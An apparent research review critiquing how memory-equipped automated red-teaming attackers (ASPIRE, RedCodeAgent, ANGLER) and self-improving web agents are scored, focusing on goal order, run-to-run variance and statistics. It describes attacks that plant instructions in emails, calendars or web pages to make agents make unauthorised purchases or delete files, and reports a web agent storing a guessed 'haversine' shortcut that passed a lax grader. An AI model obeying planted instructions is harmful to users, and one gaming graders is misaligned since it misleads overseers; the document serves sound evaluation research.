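Unlike AutoDAN-Turbo, this attacker keeps learning while Zhou and colleagues score it, so its ASR is an average over a stream of 240 goals. For one target, Llama 3.1 70B, they describe its memory as empty during the first tenth of the goals. By the last tenth, the attacker was more often choosing effective methods that used few resources. A different order of goals could therefore have given a different score. Guo and colleagues tested this directly for their own attacker.

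The memory can also start with data from earlier sessions. The main results cover four targets but don't give the memory's starting state for each. If the attacker kept its memory from one target to the next, the later targets faced a more experienced opponent.

The attacker starts with a toolbox of attack methods even when its memory is empty. People designed the first four methods, and an AI agent added eight more, some drawn from published research and some it invented itself. The agent checked each new method on a subset of HarmBench and revised any that succeeded less than 30% of the time. The attacker therefore had some practice on the benchmark before the scored run, and its toolbox included the results of these checks along with the methods.

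Much of the attacker's strength came from four methods that people had already designed. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the full system scored 82%, and a version with only those four methods scored 75%. One of them, an expert-written template, scored 63% on its own.

Zhou and colleagues also ran each of the ten most successful combinations from the attacker's memory separately on HarmBench, because a success rate recorded during learning may not hold for every goal. The best combination scored 83%, slightly more than the full system. By the end, then, the attacker had found a single combination that worked as well as choosing one for each goal, although picking the best of ten on the same benchmark probably inflates the score a little.

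They count queries made during evaluation separately from those made outside it, which is clearer than giving a single total. For Llama 3.1 70B, they list 14 queries per test case during evaluation and 82 outside it, compared with 8 and 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo. But the 82 queries don't include the work that researchers had already put into the published attacks. Any attacker that starts with other people's discoveries benefits from earlier practice that its query count leaves out.

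### ASPIRE: lessons from unnamed runs

*ASPIRE*, by researchers mainly at Google, tests AI agents that read outside content and use tools. Its attacker plants instructions in places such as emails or calendar entries and checks whether the agent acts on them. The attacker's long-term memory stores advice about the search rather than attacks to reuse, such as when to try a different place or give up on an approach. Before each decision, the attacker retrieves advice that fits the situation, but it can override that advice if the current target behaves differently.

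Memory raised the ASR by an average of about seven percentage points across four attacker models and two benchmarks. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target, it raised the ASR from 45.0% to 52.4% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated services such as banking and travel.

*ASPIRE* doesn't specify which earlier runs filled the memory the attacker started with when it reached the higher figure. One sample lesson includes counts of 23 failures in 23 tests in "Slack" and 14 in 22 in "Bank". AgentDojo's scored domains include Slack and banking, so the attacker may have practised in the same environments where it was later scored.

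The seven-point gain is also hard to interpret because the attacker writes its own tests, up to 16 in each of eight rounds, and the ASR is the share of those tests that succeed. Advice to abandon an unpromising approach can raise the ASR by making attacks better or by replacing hard tests with easier ones. A higher ASR can also come with fewer discoveries. In another experiment, a version that only followed up promising leads had an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored had an ASR of 40.0% and found 81. A count of distinct vulnerabilities with and without memory would be more informative than the effect on the ASR that *ASPIRE* reports.

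The same freedom complicates the comparison with older attackers. One of them, VeriGrey, scored 67.8% on AgentDojo against Gemini 2.5 Flash, by a slightly different measure of success, but no more than 0.7% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. This is strong evidence that newer models resist the older attacks, but weaker evidence that *ASPIRE*'s attacker is 50 points better than VeriGrey, because VeriGrey was given fixed user tasks, while *ASPIRE*'s attacker could choose its target harm and write the user's request.

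## RedCodeAgent: a direct test of memory and goal order

Guo and colleagues ran their attacker, RedCodeAgent, with its goals in two orders to test whether the order matters. They also ran it with its memory switched off.

RedCodeAgent's two main targets are OpenCodeInterpreter and a coding agent built on ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions. Both are older research systems, so the scores don't measure today's coding agents.

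The 810 goals come from a benchmark with 27 risk scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive system file, and 30 cases in each. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented the original version, which had 25 scenarios, in *RedCode*. They wrote one seed case per scenario by hand, then used language models to produce variants, for instance by renaming variables or switching to another code library. The 30 cases in a scenario are therefore closely related.

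A script judges each attempt. Where possible, it inspects the sandbox, for example to check whether a file was deleted. Otherwise, it only looks for expected text in the output, which is weaker evidence. The attacker receives the verdict and the reason for it, and can keep trying for up to 35 steps.

### How a success becomes an example

To choose its three examples for each new case, the attacker ranks its stored successes by a score:

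score = similarity to the new case − penalty for a long trajectory

The trajectory is the series of steps the attacker took, each either a call to an attack tool or a query to the target. A factor ρ, normally 0.02, sets the size of the penalty.

If each step lowers a record's score by 0.02, a stored success with similarity 0.90 that took ten steps scores 0.70. One with similarity 0.80 that took three steps scores 0.74, so it ranks higher despite being less similar. If the attacker had happened to break the first case in three steps as well, that record would score 0.84 and rank first.

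The examples therefore depend on what happened earlier in the run. The same case leaves a different record if the attacker takes a longer route to break it. A method that works quickly early on also has an advantage, because the attacker will see and use it more often and store more successes with it.

### What memory added

Guo and colleagues ran the attacker in three ways. In the first, which produced their main results, it worked through one scenario at a time and started each with an empty memory. This made 27 separate carry-over runs of 30 cases each. In the second, they shuffled all 810 cases and let the attacker use its successes from any scenario. The third used the same shuffled order with no memory, so it was a reset run.

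| Run | OpenCodeInterpreter | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests, no attacker | 55.46% | 56.67% |
| Shuffled, no memory | 61.23% | 68.02% |
| Shuffled, shared memory | 70.25% | 77.78% |
| One scenario at a time, separate memories | 72.47% | 75.93% |
| One scenario at a time, 36 successes stored at the start | 70.86% | – |

The two shuffled runs differ only in memory. Memory added 9.8 points against the ReAct agent, about the same as the nine-point gain against OpenCodeInterpreter. AutoDAN-Turbo did not include this cold-start comparison.

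Those figures understate how much memory helps when the original request fails. The attacker always tries the original request first, and more than half of these requests succeed without any attack. Memory could therefore make much difference in only about 360 cases against OpenCodeInterpreter. It added 73 successes, equal to about a fifth of those cases.

Memory also accounts for RedCodeAgent's lead over a much simpler approach. Guo and colleagues tried each request as written and with each of four existing attacks, and counted a case as broken if any of the five attempts worked. This approach scored 68.64% against OpenCodeInterpreter, seven percentage points more than RedCodeAgent without memory.

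### Did the order matter?

Guo and colleagues conclude that the order of the cases "has little impact" on the attacker's effectiveness. Compared with shuffling the cases, working through one scenario at a time gave an attack success rate 2.2 points higher against OpenCodeInterpreter and 1.9 points lower against the ReAct agent.

If the 810 outcomes were independent, each ASR would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two ASRs would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The memory effect is roughly four times the latter, so it is clearly distinguishable from noise. The differences between the two arrangements are no larger than the noise.

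This is a rough estimate. The variants of each seed form a cluster, so the true error may be larger. Clustering can affect whether a result is significant. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), reordering a tool list significantly raised the ASR for three agents when each case counted as one observation, but for only two when each scenario did. But Guo and colleagues used the same cases in every run, which removes some of the noise that the formula assumes.

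Even by this standard, the results don't show that the effect is close to zero, because it would be hard to rule out an effect of five or six points in one direction against OpenCodeInterpreter, or in the other against the ReAct agent. Guo and colleagues also interpret small differences inconsistently. When they gave the attacker a stronger language model, its ASR rose by 1.6 points, from 72.47% to 74.07%, and they concluded that a stronger model can improve performance, though they called the gain limited. Yet they dismissed a larger difference of 2.2 points in the order test.

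Repeated runs would help show how much of this is noise, but Guo and colleagues describe only one shuffled order and no repeats. They list three ASRs for the original requests against OpenCodeInterpreter (55.46%, 55.19% and 54.44%). If these come from separate runs of the same test, the score varies by about one percentage point even without an attacker, and a learning attacker could make it vary more.

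A more basic problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because shuffling the cases also gave the attacker access to successes from every scenario.

| | Separate memory for each scenario | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario at a time | 72.47% and 75.93% | no run |
| All cases shuffled | no run | 70.25% and 77.78% |

The two effects could partly cancel. If sharing memory raised the ASR by four points and shuffling lowered it by six, the ASR would fall by only two points, and order would seem unimportant even though it mattered.

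Guo and colleagues set out to test whether the order in which the attacker takes the 27 scenarios matters. Their first arrangement can't test this because the attacker starts every scenario with an empty memory, so a different order would change the results only by chance. Order could matter only in the single shuffled run with shared memory, and there is no run in a second order to compare it with.

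### Starting with 36 successes

In another experiment, the attacker started with 36 selected successes in memory, zero to three from each scenario. It then worked through one scenario at a time against OpenCodeInterpreter. The ASR was 70.86%, compared with 72.47% when it started with an empty memory, a difference of 13 cases out of 810. Guo and colleagues suggest that preloading adds little because the attacker can find effective strategies by itself.

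That may be right, but the test would probably not have detected a benefit even if there was one. An attacker with a 70% success rate collects three successes of its own in about four cases. If three successes are all it needs, preloading can improve only the first four of every 30 cases. Memory's whole gain was 9 to 11 points and came, on this assumption, from the other 26 cases, so preloading could add only another one or two points, which is less than the noise.

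A plot of success against position in the run would be more sensitive than the overall average. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) includes such a plot for an attacker that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. The attacker did better early in the run with preloaded memory, but the version that started with empty memory gradually caught up. An average over a long enough run would have hidden most of that early advantage.

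Preloading may also have helped in only some of Guo and colleagues' scenarios. A scenario with no stored successes may well be one of the hardest, where a good example would help most.

### Why order might matter little here

If the true effect of order is small for RedCodeAgent, the structure of the benchmark could be the reason. Guo and colleagues did not separately test the following hypotheses.

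One possibility is that the attacker learns mainly from other cases in the same scenario. The lookup should favour those cases because they are so similar. In a shuffled run, the first case of a scenario has no earlier cases from that scenario to learn from, the second has one, and so on up to the thirtieth, just as when the attacker takes the scenario on its own. Cases from other scenarios come in between, but the attacker has little use for them. Mixing the scenarios would then leave the expected ASR almost unchanged, however much the attacker learned from its memory.

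An experiment with the length penalty, ρ, fits this idea. Guo and colleagues set ρ to 0, 0.02 and 1, and the attacker's ASR was 70.12%, 72.47% and 73.70%, respectively. At 1, the penalty should outweigh most differences in similarity, so the attacker would get the shortest successes instead of the most similar ones, yet ASR did not fall. The memory in these runs apparently held only successes from the current scenario, so the result suggests that those successes are about equally useful, but it doesn't show how useful a success from a different scenario would be.

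Learning may also saturate early. If the attacker learns what it needs from its first few successes in a scenario, most of the 30 cases come after the learning is over, whatever their order. This is more plausible for easy scenarios than for hard ones. At a 10% success rate, the attacker would need the whole scenario to collect about three successes. The shuffled attacker could use successes from other scenarios, while the attacker with separate memories would have almost nothing to look up. Any effect of the arrangement should therefore be easiest to find in the hardest scenarios.

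Other attackers keep learning for much longer. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed an attacker through 400 harmful requests. The attacker averaged 19.7 attempts per goal over the first 50 goals and 10.9 over the last 50. The goals were in one fixed shuffled order, so some of this fall could come from easier goals late in the list. In a separate test on 150 goals, removing the attacker's memory lowered the ASR from 93.3% to 72.0%. In a study by He and colleagues, success kept rising through the run when the attacker could add to its memory, but levelled off early when it could not. If early saturation explains RedCodeAgent's results, it may not extend to attackers like these.

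The last hypothesis is that order had little room to make a difference. More than half of the benchmark's cases succeed with the original request, and order can't do much for those. A two-point effect on the overall ASR would be nearly five points on the remaining cases.

These explanations also apply only to targets that start each case afresh. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that success rates varied with the order of the attacks when the target itself kept a memory, though it ran only ten trials of each sequence.

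### Runs that would measure an order effect

The most useful single addition would be a run that takes one scenario at a time but keeps the memory from scenario to scenario. Comparing it with the shuffled run would isolate the effect of order, and comparing it with the original run would isolate the effect of the memory's scope.

To separate the effect of order from chance, the experimenter also needs to test several shuffled orders and run each at least twice, starting every run with an empty memory. If two runs of the same order differ as much as runs of different orders, there is no sign of an order effect.

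Random orders alone could miss a large effect, because each spreads the easy and hard cases fairly evenly. In the twenty-goal example, putting the easy goals first instead of the hard ones raised the expected ASR by 12 points, but comparing two shuffles would not reveal that gap. For RedCodeAgent, the success rates of the original requests already rank the scenarios reasonably well by difficulty. The experimenter could run the scenarios from easiest to hardest and then from hardest to easiest, with shared memory both times.

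None of this would take very long. RedCodeAgent took an average of 121 seconds per case against OpenCodeInterpreter, so a full run of 810 cases takes about 27 hours, and separate runs can be done in parallel. Outsiders could not easily do it, at least at first, because in April 2026 Guo and colleagues' public code repository still held only a notice that they were organising the code.

For now, RedCodeAgent provides good evidence that memory helps an attacker and weak evidence that goal order doesn't matter. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents with memory, using repeated runs and two shuffled orders, and found that order mattered a good deal.

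## Web agents with memory: how task order changed the result

Ye and colleagues tested web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites by clicking and typing. Here the learner is the system under test, and there is no attacker. The two equations for a learning attacker apply equally well when the system under test has the memory. Running the agent with memory is a carry-over run, and running the same agent without memory is a reset run.

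### Two memory methods, three orders

Ye and colleagues compared two existing memory methods. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns successful attempts into short reusable procedures and shows the agent all of them on every later task. ReasoningBank writes more general lessons from both failures and successes, and retrieves only the most relevant ones. For both methods, they gave the model that writes the memory the actual outcome of each task. Earlier studies had used a language model's verdict, which Ye and colleagues found noisy.

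Ye and colleagues used three benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks on sites such as an online shop, a forum and a map), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also require looking at images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Most earlier studies had run each system once, in the order of the benchmark's task numbers. Ye and colleagues ran every setting three times, and on WebArena and VisualWebArena they repeated the experiment in two shuffled orders.

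| Order | WebArena, AWM | WebArena, ReasoningBank | VisualWebArena, AWM | VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Default order | 54.1% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| First shuffle | 49.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Second shuffle | 49.8% | 50.7% | 52.9% | 56.4% |

In the default task order, ReasoningBank raised the WebArena score by 1.5 points. Ye and colleagues tested this gain by treating each run as a single unit, as is necessary for a system that learns, and got p = 0.23. If memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 23% of such comparisons. With six runs per condition instead of three, the gain was 1.4 points and p was 0.07.

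In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank scored on average 4.5 points below the agent without memory. A p-value of 0.23 for a 1.5-point gain implies a standard error of roughly one point, so a 4.5-point loss is too large to be noise. Such a loss could not occur in the twenty-goal example, where memory can only help and even the worst order beats the reset run.

Most of the change came from two of WebArena's six domains. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, ReasoningBank scored 59.3% in the default order and about 46% in both shuffles, compared with 53.9% without memory. On shopping tasks, it scored 52.8% in the default order and 42.4% and 44.4% in the shuffles, compared with 45.8% without memory. Shuffling had no consistent effect on the forum tasks. It also did not hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, where only AWM's score fell.

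The effect also appeared in the two other models that Ye and colleagues tried, though it was about half as large as with GPT-5-mini. The first shuffle lowered ReasoningBank's WebArena score from 40.5% to 37.0% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 51.0% to 48.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models now have stronger successors, for which memory may matter less. ReasoningBank's developers had reported that memory raised the score from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT-5-mini agent scored 55.3% without memory on a set of the same size, which leaves less room for memory to improve the score.

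### An easy start hidden in the task numbers

Ye and colleagues found that WebArena's default task order, which looks arbitrary, runs roughly from easy to hard. They plotted the success rate of the agent without memory for three task sequences, using a moving average over 30 tasks. In two of the sequences, the rate started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about task 150. They suggest that WebArena's developers wrote simple tasks first and harder ones later.

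The order of the tasks makes no difference to the final score of an agent without memory. When easy tasks come first, an agent with memory collects working methods on them before it needs those methods on hard tasks. Earlier studies credited the whole gain to the memory method, but part of it may have come from the numbering of the tasks.

The two shuffles gave nearly the same results, within a point of each other for both methods on WebArena. Researchers who compared only random orders would have concluded that order hardly matters. Guo and colleagues could have made the same mistake with RedCodeAgent, because they based their finding of a weak order effect on a single shuffled run.

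The easy start may not explain the whole difference. Shuffling also separates similar tasks that may have been adjacent in the default order, and a lesson may help an agent more on the next task than 300 tasks later. Running the default order backwards would help distinguish these explanations, because it would reverse the order of difficulty but keep neighbouring tasks together. Ye and colleagues didn't include such a run.

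Bad lessons from early failures can't fully explain the loss either, because AWM stores procedures only from successful attempts and lost about as much on WebArena as ReasoningBank did.

### How one workaround spread

Memory also made repeated runs of the same experiment differ more. Ye and colleagues compared the standard deviation across three runs with and without memory, for two methods in twelve domains, and found it was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 cases. The largest gap between the best and worst run was 10.4 points, for ReasoningBank on WebArena tasks that involve several sites. That domain has only 48 tasks, so the gap amounts to five tasks. In the map domain, the gap was 8.3 points with memory and 2.8 without.

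Some of these increases are large because the baseline's scores happened to vary unusually little. On SCUBA's administrator tasks, the standard deviation was 2.1 points with AWM and 0.3 for the baseline, an increase of 600%. The three baseline runs differed by only one task out of 158. But the agent completed 39% of the tasks at least once in the three runs and 14% every time, so the result for a quarter of them changed between runs. If each of those tasks passes or fails independently, a run's score should have a standard deviation of about two points, so AWM's 2.1 is ordinary noise.

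Across all twelve domains, the same rough calculation puts the baseline's variance at about half the level expected from independent tasks, AWM's slightly above that level, and ReasoningBank's at about one and a half times that level. So ReasoningBank probably adds variance, but less than the count of 17 out of 24 suggests. With six runs, its standard deviation was still larger than the baseline's in five of WebArena's six domains. The evidence from the other models is weaker. Memory raised the standard deviation in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

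The map tasks show how a chance event can have a lasting effect on the agent's memory. The map website sometimes fails to load a route. This happened in a task where the agent had to check whether a university in Pittsburgh is within an hour's drive of the airport. The agent took the two places' coordinates from the page address, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula (which gives distances on a sphere) and guessed the driving time. It answered yes. The scoring rule only required the word "yes", so the agent passed and stored this method as a reliable fallback.

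Whether the agent learns this trick in a given run seems to depend on luck. Once the trick is in memory, the agent retrieves it on later map tasks, and the earlier it is stored, the more often the agent uses it. Ye and colleagues call such memories "contagious" and suggest that they contribute to the variance between runs. They didn't remove the trick from a run to measure how much it contributed.

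Other bad lessons came from a mismatch between the memory writer and the test. The writer had no information that the agent could only use a browser, so it kept recommending programming interfaces. It also advised asking the user for confirmation, which can leave the agent waiting until its time runs out. In another case, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent "$0.00" on a certain day, but the scoring program marked it wrong because it required "0". The agent then stored advice for later tasks to look for purchases under other accounts.

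Ye and colleagues tried three fixes. They gave the memory writer the scoring rules and results after each task, told it which clicks and entries had failed, and instructed it to avoid advice that the agent couldn't follow. Together, the fixes raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in the first shuffle and 1.1 in the second, and left it about the same in the default order.

The reported recovery is 31% of the loss. That roughly matches the average gain of two points divided by the six-point drop from the default order to the shuffled ones. Measured against the 4.5-point shortfall from the agent without memory, the same gain is about 44%. On either measure, most of the loss remains unexplained, and the agent still did worse with its improved memory than with none.

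### Streams that mix six benchmarks

A real agent may switch between different kinds of work. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, including use of phone-style apps, function calling, software repair and customer service, and arranged them in three ways. In separate streams, the agent starts each benchmark with an empty memory. In a sequential stream, it goes through the six benchmarks in a fixed order and keeps its memory throughout. In an interleaved stream, it also keeps its memory, but all 300 tasks are shuffled together. RedCodeAgent's order test had no run like the sequential stream.

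The study tested five memory methods with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each pairing of method and model ran in three shuffled task orders. The agents were never told the true results and had to judge their own work.

Memory raised the average score by 1.4 points in separate streams, 0.75 in sequential ones and 0.9 in interleaved ones. The effect also depended on the kind of memory. ACE, which writes everything it has learned into the agent's instructions, gained 2.3 points in separate streams and lost 1.3 in interleaved ones. Methods that look up only relevant entries did best in interleaved streams. This makes sense, since advice on software repair is of little use to an agent doing customer service.

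The effect of memory also varied by model. Gemini gained 2.4 points on average and Claude 1.2, while GPT-5.4 lost slightly in all three kinds of stream. Yan and colleagues conclude that a model has to succeed often enough to collect useful experience. That is plausible, but they tested only three models, and they measured each model's gain against a single set of scores without memory, reported with no spread. On Tau2, the customer-service benchmark, Claude scored 80% without memory and averaged 86.7% with it. That difference accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 points Claude gained overall, so an unlucky baseline run could explain much of the gain.

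Scores on single benchmarks varied enormously between the three shuffled orders.

| Model and memory method | Stream | Benchmark | No memory | Score in each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, A-Mem | Separate | Tau2 | 50% | 12%, 54%, 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Harness | Sequential | Tau2 | 80% | 94%, 42%, 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, A-Mem | Separate | BFCL (function calling) | 58% | 62%, 26%, 74% |

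For GPT-5.4 with A-Mem, the average of the three scores is exactly the score without memory, even though memory nearly wiped out the agent's ability in one order and added 34 points in another. These are among the most extreme cases, and many others varied by only a few points. But a 50-point swing on one benchmark moves a six-benchmark average by more than eight points, so the differences of about half a point between the three kinds of stream mean little.

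The swings may not all be due to order, because each order ran only once. The design does contain some accidental repeats, because the app benchmark comes first in the sequential stream. The agent therefore meets the same tasks in the same order, with the same empty memory at the start, as it does in the separate stream. In one such pair, Gemini with the Harness method scored 36.0% and 43.0%, so chance alone can produce a gap of seven points. Only repeats on Tau2 could show whether chance can also produce a gap of 72 points.

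Another weakness is that the benchmarks always run in the same order. Tau2 comes last, so its sequential score measures customer service after five other kinds of work, but the evaluation doesn't measure how starting with customer service affects the other five. A second sequence that started with Tau2 would show whether Tau2's score drops because of its position or because of the benchmark itself.

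### Five shuffles and one reversal

When an agent's memory carries over between scored tasks, task order affects both what it learns and which tasks it faces before it has learned much. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Prologue*, isolated the effect on learning. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, build its memory from a stream of programming problems in five shuffled orders, then froze each final memory and tested the model with it on the same set of separate problems. Scores still differed noticeably between orders for both memory methods tested, which showed that order had changed what the model learned.

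More practice didn't always improve the memory. When Chen and colleagues saved the memory at five points along streams of science and engineering questions, its test score often rose at first and later stalled or fell. They therefore built a controller, Janus, that sometimes tests a proposed change to the memory on a small set of past tasks and rejects it if the old memory does better. In one case, a single update would have lowered the score on those tasks from 58.3% to 25.0%. With Janus, the final scores were higher and differed less between the five task orders.

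The size of that improvement is uncertain. On the science questions, Janus scored 81.5% with its standard setting of 20 stored check tasks, but 74.9% with 15 and 76.9% with 25. There is no obvious reason why 20 would work so much better than 15 or 25, so some of the difference is probably noise.

All five orders were random. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) made a sharper comparison in *Evo-Memory* by running agents from easy to hard and then from hard to easy, on 134 simulated household tasks and 90 simulated science tasks. The table gives the average success rate over the two sets of tasks.

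| Memory method | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|
| ExpRecent (keeps summaries of recent tasks) | 57% | 60% |
| ExpRAG (looks up similar past tasks) | 57% | 69% |
| ReMem (also reviews and prunes its memory) | 77% | 81% |

All three did better when the hard tasks came first, the opposite of what we would expect from the easy-to-hard explanation. Wei and colleagues think the agent learns more from succeeding on a hard task than on an easy one. This can help only if the agent succeeds on some hard tasks early. In the twenty-goal example, the attacker rarely did, so starting with the hard goals lowered its score by 12 points.

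This is a single comparison with no reported spread between runs. Learning agents vary enough that differences of three or four points could easily be chance, though ExpRAG's 12 points are harder to dismiss. The result still makes it risky to assume that easy-first is always the favourable order.

### Which results apply to attackers

An attacker with memory depends on early luck in the same way, so its runs will very likely vary too. Its goals also come from a file written in some order, perhaps grouped by type of harm or with the obvious cases first. Checking whether that order creates a hidden curriculum takes little work, because a reset run already shows which goals are easy, and plotting success against file position would reveal any trend.

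False lessons should also spread in attackers whenever a lax judge accepts something like the haversine trick. Storing failed attempts can be worse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ExpRAG succeeded on 59% of Wei and colleagues' household tasks in the main test, but on 25% when it stored failed attempts along with successful ones. Attackers such as RedCodeAgent avoid that problem because they store only successes.

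The size of the loss probably doesn't carry over to attackers. Ye and colleagues' agent had one attempt at each task, so a misleading memory could make it fail the task. An attacker usually gets many attempts at a goal and needs only one success. Suppose bad memory cuts the chance of success per attempt by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. The attack success rate falls by the same quarter if the attacker gets one attempt, but only from 98.8% to 96.1% if it gets 20 independent attempts. Bad memory would mainly increase the number of attempts needed, which a plain success rate doesn't measure.

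Making many attempts protects less against the order effect when goals are hard. If the chance of success per attempt falls from 1% to 0.75%, the success rate over 20 attempts falls from 18% to 14%, a relative drop of nearly a quarter. The protection also disappears if the memory steers every attempt in the same wrong direction, since 20 versions of one bad idea may all fail. An order effect as large as the one on WebArena is therefore most likely in attackers that get few attempts, face hard goals or follow their memory too closely.

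An average over runs can also understate what a patient attacker will achieve, because an attacker who can repeat the whole campaign can keep whatever worked. Without memory, the GPT-5-mini agent completed 54.8% of WebArena tasks in an average run, 43.3% in all three runs and 65.4% in at least one. The 65.4% is the relevant figure for such an attacker, while a company that needs dependable work would look at the 43.3%.

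## ANGLER: run length and repeatability of an adaptive benchmark

Ye and colleagues ran a learning web agent several times to measure how much its score varies. An attacker that learns while it tests web agents needs the same check, and Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report one in *ANGLER*. They checked whether the attacker's success rate stabilizes as a run gets longer and ran the complete evaluation three times against one model.

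### What adapts and what stays fixed

The targets are web agents built on eight AI models. They carry out ordinary tasks on nine simulated websites, modelled on services such as GitHub, Slack and Walmart. The attacker either adds text to the user's request or plants content on a web page to try to make the agent do something the user never asked for, such as make a purchase. When the agent stops, a program checks whether the website contains the unauthorised change.

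A *rollout* is one attempt, from when the website is reset to when the agent stops. The attacker gets 100 rollouts on each website, or 900 per target. The ASR is the share of rollouts that succeed.

The attacker starts by trying each combination of task type and attack type a set number of times, whatever the results. After that, it adapts in two ways. First, it picks an earlier attempt and has a language model revise it, often choosing near misses, in which the agent made the unauthorised change but the change was gone by the end. Second, it estimates each revised attack's chance of success from all the results so far and runs the most promising one. The estimates include deliberate randomness so that the attacker keeps trying less proven options.

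Huang and colleagues keep everything else fixed. Results don't affect which task comes next, so the attacker, unlike the one in *ASPIRE*, can't raise its score by moving to easier tasks. A program assigns the harmful goal, and the language model that revises attacks is the same for every target. The number of candidate attacks per rollout, the success checks and the website resets don't change either.

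For comparison, a non-adaptive attacker got the same tasks and the same number of rollouts but chose among valid attacks at random.

| Target | Non-adaptive ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4% | 41.2% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 31.7% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8.8% | 10.1% |
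| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Average | 15.2% | 20.4% |

### Why the curve flattens

For each target, Huang and colleagues plot the running ASR, the share of rollouts so far that succeeded. The eight curves jump around at first, become much steadier after about 75 rollouts per website, and end at the adaptive scores in the table. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest 75 rollouts as a practical minimum.

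But a running average flattens even if the attacker is still improving, because each new result counts for less. The first 75 rollouts make up three quarters of the final average. If an attacker succeeded in 10% of those and 20% of the remaining 25, its running ASR would rise only from 10% to 12.5%.

Success rates in separate blocks of rollouts are more informative. After 50 rollouts per website, the adaptive attacker had 713 successes over all targets and the non-adaptive attacker had 545. Their final scores correspond to 1,466 and 1,097 successes. The adaptive attacker therefore succeeded in 19.8% of rollouts in the first half and 20.9% in the second, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

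The gap between the two attackers' total successes grew from 168 to 369, about what two constant success rates would produce, though Huang and colleagues interpret the growth as a sign that experience becomes more useful as the search goes on. The attackers performed similarly at very small budgets, so most of the useful learning apparently happened well before the fiftieth rollout.

### Three complete runs

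A flat curve also can't show where a second run would end up. Suppose an attacker knows two approaches, one that works 10% of the time and one that works 20%. It picks between them at random until its first success, then sticks with whichever worked. In two-thirds of runs, the better approach succeeds first and the ASR settles near 20%. In the remaining third, it settles near 10%. Every curve flattens, but the standard deviation of the final ASR between runs is almost five points, and longer runs don't reduce it.

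ANGLER is partly protected against this because its attacker tries every combination early and never stops exploring. Only repeated runs can show whether that protection is enough. Huang and colleagues ran the full evaluation three times against Qwen3-VL, re-randomizing how the attacker generated and selected attacks each time.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
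| ASR | 14.6% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 1.8 points |
| Agent engaged with the planted content | 41.1% | 44.1% | 41.3% | 1.7 points |
| Agent completed the user's task | 51.9% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 1.6 points |

They conclude that the results depend little on this randomness. The measured standard deviation in ASR, 1.8 points, is indeed not far above the 1.1 points that 900 independent rollouts would give, but three runs are too few to estimate it precisely. If scores vary roughly along a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to almost 12 points. The three runs also used the same task schedule, so their spread doesn't include any effect of task order, which mattered a good deal for Ye and colleagues' agents.

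Even 1.8 points is large compared with some of the differences that Huang and colleagues interpret. Their main results use Qwen3-VL's score from run 1, the highest of the three. That score is 3.0 points above the non-adaptive attacker's, while the average of the three runs is only 1.0 point above it. Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker one at a time, and the ASR fell from 14.6% to between 10.3% and 12.0%. They attribute each drop to the part removed, but the complete attacker scored 12.1% and 11.0% in the other two runs.

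The overall advantage of adapting, which appears for all eight targets and averages five points, is more secure than the ranking of targets. Four of the targets scored between 14.6% and 17.2%, and a second run could easily put them in a different order.

### Can one target stand in for the others?

Qwen3-VL may be an unusually repeatable target. Adapting raised the ASR against it by only three points, compared with almost 16 against GPT-4o. When the attacker has more to learn about a target, the result probably depends more on how early it learns. Over 900 rollouts, an ASR near 40% also varies by chance by about 1.6 points, compared with 1.1 for one near 12%.

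Other studies that repeated their tests don't settle the question. *S1-Evo* (2026) ran each of 48 attack-benchmark pairings three times. The standard deviation of the attack success rate across a pairing's three runs averaged 1.1 points and never exceeded 2.5. With so few runs, the largest of 48 standard deviations would be expected to reach about 2.6 points even if every pairing were equally repeatable, so this range doesn't show that some pairings are less repeatable than others.

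*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle scam conversations and repeated part of the test on three targets. The standard deviations ranged from 0 to 11.5 points. The averages are consistent with groups of only six to ten tasks, in which a single task could move a score by 10 points or more. The standard deviations therefore probably vary more because the groups are small than because the targets differ.

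One target's repeatability is reasonable only as a first guess at another's. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, memory made scores vary more between runs for one model and had no consistent effect for two others.

### From one round to fifteen

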